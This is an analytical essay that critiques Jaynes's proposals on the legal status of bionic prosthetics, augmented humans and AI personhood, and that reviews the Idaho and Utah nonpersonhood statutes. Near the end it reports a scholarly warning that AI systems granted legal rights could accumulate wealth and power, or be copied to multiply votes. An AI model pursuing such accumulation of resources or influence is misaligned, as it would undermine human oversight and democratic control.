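The second case in the prosthetics paper is about compensation. An earthquake brings down the workplace of Mr Glades and Mrs McIntyre and extensively damages their computer-controlled prosthetic limbs. Mrs McIntyre is also pregnant after fertility treatment, which she chose partly so that her child would not have the bone defect that led to the loss of her limb. She has an abdominal injury and fears for the pregnancy.

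Jaynes argues that a worker who loses a biological limb can win damages for physical, emotional and economic losses, whereas one with a broken prosthetic may get only the cost of repair or replacement. The law for US federal employees partly supports this. The text published by the US Department of Labor defines "injury" to include damage to artificial limbs, but compensation is much like that for broken equipment, covering repair or replacement and the working time lost in the meantime. Outside such schemes, the classification may be uncertain. Quigley and Ayihongbe, who write mainly about British law, ask whether damage to a limb connected to the nervous system is personal injury or property damage.

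Replacing a self-learning limb may not restore what it had learned. Technicians can copy that learning into the new limb if the old one saved its code online, but if it stored everything locally, the patient must train the replacement from scratch. Jaynes thinks some courts might treat that patient more generously. This seems sensible, because a court could compensate the patient for the time and frustration of retraining without deciding whether the limb was part of the patient's body, let alone whether it had a will.

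Jaynes also doubts that Mrs McIntyre would receive compensation for a miscarriage, because the legal status of embryos from fertility treatment is uncertain in the United States. That may be a serious gap in the law, but it would affect her just as much without a prosthetic.

### What invented cases can show

The two cases are examples of speculative bioethics. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend the method as a way to test principles, draw attention to present injustices and prepare for future technologies. In one of their examples, from the philosopher James Rachels, two men each stand to gain from the death of a six-year-old cousin. The first drowns the child in the bath. The second intends to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The motive and the result are the same in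 both, so readers can concentrate on whether killing is worse than letting die.

The earthquake case lacks that control because both workers have prosthetics, so neither can be compared with a colleague who loses a biological limb. The pregnancy also raises several other questions. In a better version, the earthquake would crush one worker's biological arm and another's equally useful bionic arm, and the question would be why their payments should differ.

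Even so, Jaynes's cases show gaps in legal categories. The veteran's arm fits poorly into a division between what people do and what happens to them, and a limb that has adapted to its owner's habits is hard to treat as ordinary property. These points would stand even if nobody ever built the devices. Some need no speculation, since Quigley and Ayihongbe find similar problems in pacemakers, insulin pumps and other devices that patients already use.

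Invented cases cannot show that the devices are likely, because the author decides what the devices can do. Nor can readers use them to predict how courts would rule, because rulings would depend on statutes, precedents and evidence that Jaynes mostly leaves out. Jaynes sympathises with readers who find the veteran's case implausible, but replies that anything people can plausibly achieve through enough trial and error will eventually happen.

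Johnson and Romanis warn against this kind of reasoning. A writer who treats a technology as inevitable can skip the question of whether anyone should develop it. A regulator might, for instance, refuse to approve an arm that moves without conscious thought and gives its user no sense of touch. Jaynes does call for strict oversight of AI systems that connect to the nervous system, which makes sense only if people still have some choice about what to build.

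### Who counts as a natural human

In the *AI and Ethics* paper, Jaynes tries to define the "natural" human, as distinct from augmented people, though he calls it presumptuous to offer a definition. Under his tentative definition, a natural human belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*, has genetic material that only natural processes have altered, and shows typical human traits such as language, individual will and the use of tools. None of this may depend on computerised means to function.

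Jaynes then tests the definition on patients. Someone with a pacemaker may depend on a computer to stay alive, and so may not count as natural. Glasses may also disqualify their wearers, because some lenses adjust to the light and manufacturers use computers to make them. If computer-aided manufacture is enough, hardly anyone in a rich country is natural. Jaynes suggests that people come to see such aids as normal once the aids let patients take part in society like everyone else. That is plausible, but it makes naturalness a matter of custom, which is a weak basis for giving people different legal rights.

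Gene therapy strains the definition in another way. Doctors can treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells. The patient then carries genetic material that did not arise naturally, but looks and behaves as before. Jaynes distinguishes this from editing an embryo, which cannot consent. Yet Jaynes concludes that the law should treat either change much like owning a smartphone, as long as it is meant to prevent serious disease and does not alter traits such as skin colour or sex. This humane answer largely abandons the genetic part of the definition.

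### A graded scale of people and machines

Jaynes offers two ways to classify people. The prosthetics paper suggests separate categories, including biologically natural, genetically manipulated, computer-aided and cybernetically enhanced humans. The *AI and Ethics* paper adds a graded scale from the natural human to the autonomous AI system. Jaynes is undecided between the two and expects societies to combine them as they see fit.

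The low end of the scale covers people with no computer parts in or on their bodies, including those with modified genes. The second stage covers people with minor augmentations, such as a pacemaker that does not learn or an implant that controls a neurological disorder. The third covers technology that enhances intelligence, especially a self-learning system connected to a healthy person's brain. Beyond that, the distinction between an augmented human and an AI system in a biological body becomes unclear.

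Sergeant Güntherson, the kind of patient the prosthetics paper was written for, has no obvious place on this scale. The second stage excludes self-learning systems, and the third is for devices that affect intelligence, which a prosthetic arm does not necessarily do. Jaynes explains that too few self-learning devices existed to show where they belonged.

Jaynes wants legal responsibility to rise along the scale. People who chose to modify themselves would face stricter liability for property damage and in other lawsuits, with larger penalties the more augmented they were. Jaynes regards augmentation as a privilege and hopes the extra burden would discourage an enhanced elite from claiming a right to rule. In the addendum, Jaynes also suggests the burden might slow the spread of augmentation among the wealthy, giving other people time to catch up.

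Jaynes's rule makes some sense where an augmentation creates a particular danger. A person with a crushing bionic grip should take more care when shaking hands. But the grip has nothing to do with a car crash caused by an icy road, and the rule would apparently raise the driver's liability there too. Rich people could also pay the penalties most easily, so the rule might deter them less than everyone else.

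The rule is hardest to defend when applied to patients. Jaynes says legislation that failed to distinguish between types of device would be unjust, and places implants for neurological disorders lower on the scale than recreational ones. They offer no equally clear exemption for self-learning limbs. Güntherson could therefore face a heavier penalty because of the arm, even though the arm is the reason to doubt that the sergeant meant any harm.

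The scale also conflicts with Jaynes's opposition to discrimination. To set the level of liability, a court would have to know what technology each defendant had in their body. Yet Jaynes writes that forcing gene-therapy patients, or people who began life as edited embryos, to prove their origins would be akin to legal discrimination, and compares it to segregation by skin colour. Putting these groups at the natural end of the scale spares them that requirement for now, but people with hidden brain implants would still have to disclose the implants. Jaynes also sees merit in eventually finding a non-invasive way to identify people with modified genes, but those identified could still be treated differently in law.

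## Later essays, laws against AI personhood and other scholars' responses

Jaynes's proposals about liability and computer "will" depend on how an AI system behaves. In *The Question of Algorithmic Personhood and Being*, which the journal *J* published in August 2021, Jaynes looks for a deeper basis in energy, the subject of their 2018 talks. Jaynes (2021) argues that all souls are equal when considered as energy, and that AI systems able to communicate as humans do should therefore have legal duties and protections. Jaynes hopes to change how people see AI systems and asks readers not to judge the essay as traditional science.

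### From bytes to souls

Jaynes begins with property and wants to compare what people own online with what they own offline, but a byte has no length or volume, and two drives holding the same files can differ in size. Jaynes considers energy as a possible common measure because a walk to the shop and a web search both use some. The physics formula for work, force times distance, might show how far someone's data had travelled, but not how much digital space belongs to that person and how much to a neighbour. Jaynes concludes that courts would need a more practical measure.

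Jaynes then uses energy in another way. They draw on Shintō, the Japanese tradition in which spirits called *kami* can exist in all natural things, and on *musubi*, which they describe as a divine energy. The argument has six steps:

1. The Abrahamic faiths have historically located consciousness in the soul.
2. The soul is a form of divine energy, because it comes from God.
3. As in Shintō, this energy is present in all natural things.
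4. It can pass into manufactured objects, because their raw materials contain it.
5. An object that contains it could be conscious if it can convey information as living things do.
6. If such an object is indistinguishable from beings with souls, and acts autonomously in ways the law would normally protect or prohibit, the law should treat it as it treats them.

To show that the energy survives manufacture, Jaynes cites Kusanagi-no-Tsurugi, a legendary sword whose metal supposedly channelled *musubi*. They concede that nobody knows what the metal was and that it is unclear whether *kami* exist in modern technology.

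Few people could accept all six steps. Jaynes notes that the Abrahamic faiths generally reserve souls for humans, so a believer who thinks the soul comes from God has good reason to deny that a stone has one. Jaynes answers that Western scholars cannot give the Abrahamic view priority over traditions with at least as many followers. That is a fair reason to take Shintō seriously, but it does not make Shintō beliefs compatible with Abrahamic ones.

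Jaynes also uses "energy" in a different sense from the physical one. Engineers can measure the energy in a battery, but he describes divine energy as beyond human perception. Physical energy would not support his argument either, because everything has it. If having energy were enough for equal rights, a kettle would deserve the same rights as an adult. If the amount mattered, the kettle would deserve more, since it may draw 3,000 watts while an adult who eats 2,000 calories a day runs on about 100. A shared property supports equal rights only if it helps explain why those rights are worth having. The capacity for pain helps explain the value of a right not to be tortured, but energy does not help explain the value of any right on Jaynes's list.

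Since the energy requirement excludes nothing, only the requirement to communicate determines who gets protection. Jaynes cites the growing number of legal rights for parts of nature as support for the argument, but a river cannot communicate and would fail the test. Jaynes also makes an exception for people whose disabilities prevent them from communicating. The exception is humane, but it suggests that these people owe their legal status to something other than the ability to communicate.

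Jaynes accepts that spiritual arguments alone will not provide a modern legal basis for AI personhood. Jaynes leaves the necessary ethical theory for another work, suggesting only that it might build on the ideas of the economist Amartya Sen, who judges societies by what people are free to do in them.

### Communication as a threshold

Without the spiritual argument, Jaynes claims that AI systems deserve specific legal duties and protections once they can communicate with humans in ways that display intelligence. This standard is much easier to meet than computer "will". Taken literally, it covers ordinary chatbots, such as a customer-service bot that does exactly what its makers intended and so has shown no will. Jaynes was writing about GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI, and already thought that readers might confuse its ideas with a human's.

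The essay includes an objection from Angelo Ferraro, an AI researcher at the University of South Carolina who had corresponded with Jaynes. Ferraro argues that a being without feelings cannot value its own existence, so it makes little sense to give it a right to life. He would respect a genuinely new form of life, but not necessarily as humanity's equal.

Jaynes replies that human feelings arise partly from electrochemical signals, so electrical signals alone might produce desires. That is a reasonable point about what may be possible. They add that a sophisticated system could argue for its need for power, or complain that being hit had damaged it, but a phone's low-battery warning does not show that it minds switching off. Jaynes also admits that Japanese fiction, which supplies much of the essay's evidence, seldom portrays AI characters without emotions. They say this counts against the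 idea of intelligent life without feelings.

The essay's most practical argument is that if users can freely abuse AI characters, they will sometimes abuse humans by mistake. In a virtual world, people may not know whether a human or an AI system controls the character they are talking to. Jaynes imagines combining a text generator with Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer with a synthetic voice and a large following. Labels could prevent such mistakes, but Jaynes expects people to resist them as a threat to liberty and a source of new discrimination. The danger is real, but a platform could protect humans by forbidding the abuse of any character, without anyone having to decide whether AI systems have rights.

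### Owning an intelligent system

In *I Am Not Your Robot*, Jaynes (2022) applies similar reasoning to ownership. In the abstract, they doubt that a human can legally own a self-learning system that has human-level intelligence or displays it convincingly enough, because the international community has effectively banned owning beings that behave as intelligently as humans. The *J* essay, which came out while this article was in press, describes the lack of protection for AI systems as leading to a new enslaved race.

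However, the ban on slavery does not depend on intelligence. It protects a newborn baby, who can do far less than a sheepdog, yet a farmer may own the dog. To extend the ban to AI systems, Jaynes would need to show, as in 2019, that ownership harms them. Relying on a convincing display would also let a developer keep its property by making the system talk less like a person, even if nothing else about it changed.

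### The Idaho and Utah statutes

Jaynes assumed in 2019 that states would start making AI systems citizens. Idaho and Utah have instead passed nonpersonhood statutes, which forbid recognizing AI systems, animals, nature or objects as legal persons. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) gives a detailed history of both statutes.

Representative Tammy Nichols introduced Idaho's bill in February 2022. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that arguably covered humans and companies. The replacement specified nonhuman animals and preserved the status of companies and municipalities. It passed the House by 50 to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5. Governor Brad Little signed it on 31 March 2022, and it took effect on 1 July. The statute is two sentences long and does not define personhood.

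Utah's statute, which Governor Spencer Cox signed on 20 March 2024, is more thorough. It prohibits courts, the legislature, local governments and many state agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven categories of thing, which include AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, but not companies. The statute defines legal personhood to cover the rights and obligations of other legal persons as well as those of humans, so it rules out even a limited, company-like status for AI systems.

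Both laws mainly limit judges, who might otherwise have extended personhood to AI systems case by case. AI systems had no rights before the laws passed, and a later legislature could repeal either law. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, challenged Utah's statute under the state constitution. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide, so the constitutional questions remain open.

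The statutes block Jaynes's eight rights, which include recognition as a person before the law, but they may still allow the basic protection he proposes for systems with a will. Both states forbid cruelty to animals without treating them as persons, and a legislature could protect AI systems in the same way. In Utah, though, a court would have to decide whether a single protection counted as "legal rights" under the statute's definition.

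Jaynes's three-page comment of 2024 responds to the two laws. It has no abstract, and its subtitle, *A cautionary tale from Idaho and Utah*, suggests disapproval but doesn't show whether Jaynes objects to the policy, the drafting or both.

### Later bills

In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) count similar bills in twelve states since 2022. They list four as law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota's inclusion is doubtful because, according to Liebman, its legislature replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state law before passing the bill. The original draft would have denied personhood even to corporations.

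AI was a minor concern in Idaho, where Nichols said the agriculture industry had alerted her to the danger of animal personhood. Since 2025 the bills have focused on AI. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems "non-sentient" and say they cannot marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. Representative Cody Maynard, who filed a bill against AI personhood in Oklahoma, compared AI to a hammer, SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of research on the bills, reports that many have nearly identical wording, that states coordinated and that experts had little input.

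Alexander and Caviola object to the declarations that AI systems are not conscious because legislators cannot settle that question by voting. Jaynes's doubts about defining consciousness in machines are another reason to object to the declarations. The bans on marriage and property ownership are easier to defend, because they concern what the law permits, which legislators can decide, and make no claim about what AI systems experience.

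Religion matters in these debates, though not in the way Jaynes hoped. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that God made only humans in his image, which is close to the Abrahamic view that Jaynes's argument about souls starts from. In Utah, a campaigner told legislators that the Great Salt Lake was sacred and had an inherent right to flourish, and a supporter of the bill told them that humans were stewards of nature and not its equals. The legislators passed the bill. Jaynes's appeal to Shintō gives people like Claggett no reason to change their minds.

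*Legal Personhood of Potential People* raises a question of consistency, since Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. If an embryo's potential is enough for personhood, perhaps an AI system's potential should be too. In the *J* essay, Jaynes similarly complains that people accept fertility treatment with modified DNA as a way to create life but dismiss AI systems as machinery. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an embryo that develops normally becomes a particular child who can suffer, while an AI system may never develop feelings and its developer may replace it with a different one.

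### Liebman's criticism

Liebman argues that the statutes conflict with both leading theories of legal personhood. According to the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. The legal scholar Visa Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of protections, powers and liabilities, none of which is essential. A small child, for example, is a legal person but cannot make most contracts.

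The conflict is clearest for animals. Idaho and Utah require people to feed many animals and forbid torturing them, and Utah allows a pet to benefit from a trust. Liebman regards these protections as rights, so under the orthodox theory the animals are already limited legal persons. Kurki's theory has no sharp boundary for a state to enforce. Liebman asks whether a judge in Idaho or Utah could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not to property, and whether a city could tax an AI system.

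His argument is weaker for AI. Liebman concedes that AI systems do not have legal rights as such, so under the orthodox theory, as under the statutes, they are not legal persons. He relies instead on Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI systems run. But a company can be a legal person even if whatever manages it is not. Alexander and Caviola think the laws may allow this arrangement.

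Liebman is more persuasive about the quality of the debates. Nichols's only example involving AI was a planned robot brothel in Texas, whose robots she said were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and Houston had banned the business. The sponsors also claimed that campaigners wanted animals, nature and AI systems to have the same rights as humans. Liebman replies that advocates of nonhuman personhood don't want this. Jaynes comes closer than most to the position the sponsors attacked, since Jaynes's charter gives an AI system's opinions the same weight as a human's and demands equal protection under the law.

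However, a law can be right even if its sponsors argue for it poorly. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection that victims might have nobody to sue is a better reason to refuse AI personhood than any Nichols gave. Liebman mentions such dangers mainly in footnotes. He concludes that courts should not automatically leave personhood questions to legislatures, but a judge would also face the problem of who should compensate victims.

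Liebman and Jaynes also disagree about what personhood is. Jaynes looks for a fact about AI systems, such as a soul, a will or the ability to communicate, that would oblige the law to recognise them. Liebman thinks that the concept has no stable meaning and that political values determine who qualifies. The votes fit his account fairly well, since Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the two bills. If he is right, advocates of AI rights need to persuade people that AI systems have interests worth protecting, which a better definition of a person would not do.

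### Jaynes in the recent debate

Liebman does not cite Jaynes, even though Jaynes's 2024 comment covers the same two statutes. The only earlier analysis of Idaho's AI provision he names is Halsey's. Alexander and Caviola do not mention Jaynes either. PhilArchive listed no citations of the comment by February 2025, but that is weak evidence because the comment was less than a year old and such archives miss many citations. Ferraro engaged with Jaynes's ideas in private e-mails that Jaynes chose to publish, which is different from a scholar taking up the work independently.

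Alexander and Caviola describe a stronger version of Jaynes's argument about liability, citing Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein. An AI system with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them. If it could own property and make contracts, courts could deter it from breaking the law by threatening to take these resources away. Such deterrence does not require the system to be conscious, and it gives AI property a clearer purpose than paying off a developer. Alexander and Caviola admit that nobody knows whether such incentives would work. They also warn that AI systems could use legal rights to accumulate wealth and power, and that a company could create huge numbers of voters by copying one system. The risk of copied voters is a serious problem for Jaynes's proposal of citizenship, although a narrow ban on AI voting would deal with it.

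In 2025, Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard distinguished fictional legal personhood, which companies have, from legal identity, which humans have. Jaynes does not make this distinction. Jaynes's argument about untraceable code supports at most a company-like status that would help courts assign liability, but Jaynes proposes rights to life, liberty and freedom from servitude, which make sense only for a being that matters in itself.

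Chesterman argues that neither the practical nor the moral grounds for AI personhood are sufficient yet. Alexander and Caviola think that today's language models probably should not have it. Both positions are compatible with recognising some future system as a person, but Utah's courts could not do so unless the legislature changed the law. Jaynes wants lawmakers to draft the rights before such a system exists, which would be useful preparation only if they could say what evidence would show that it existed.
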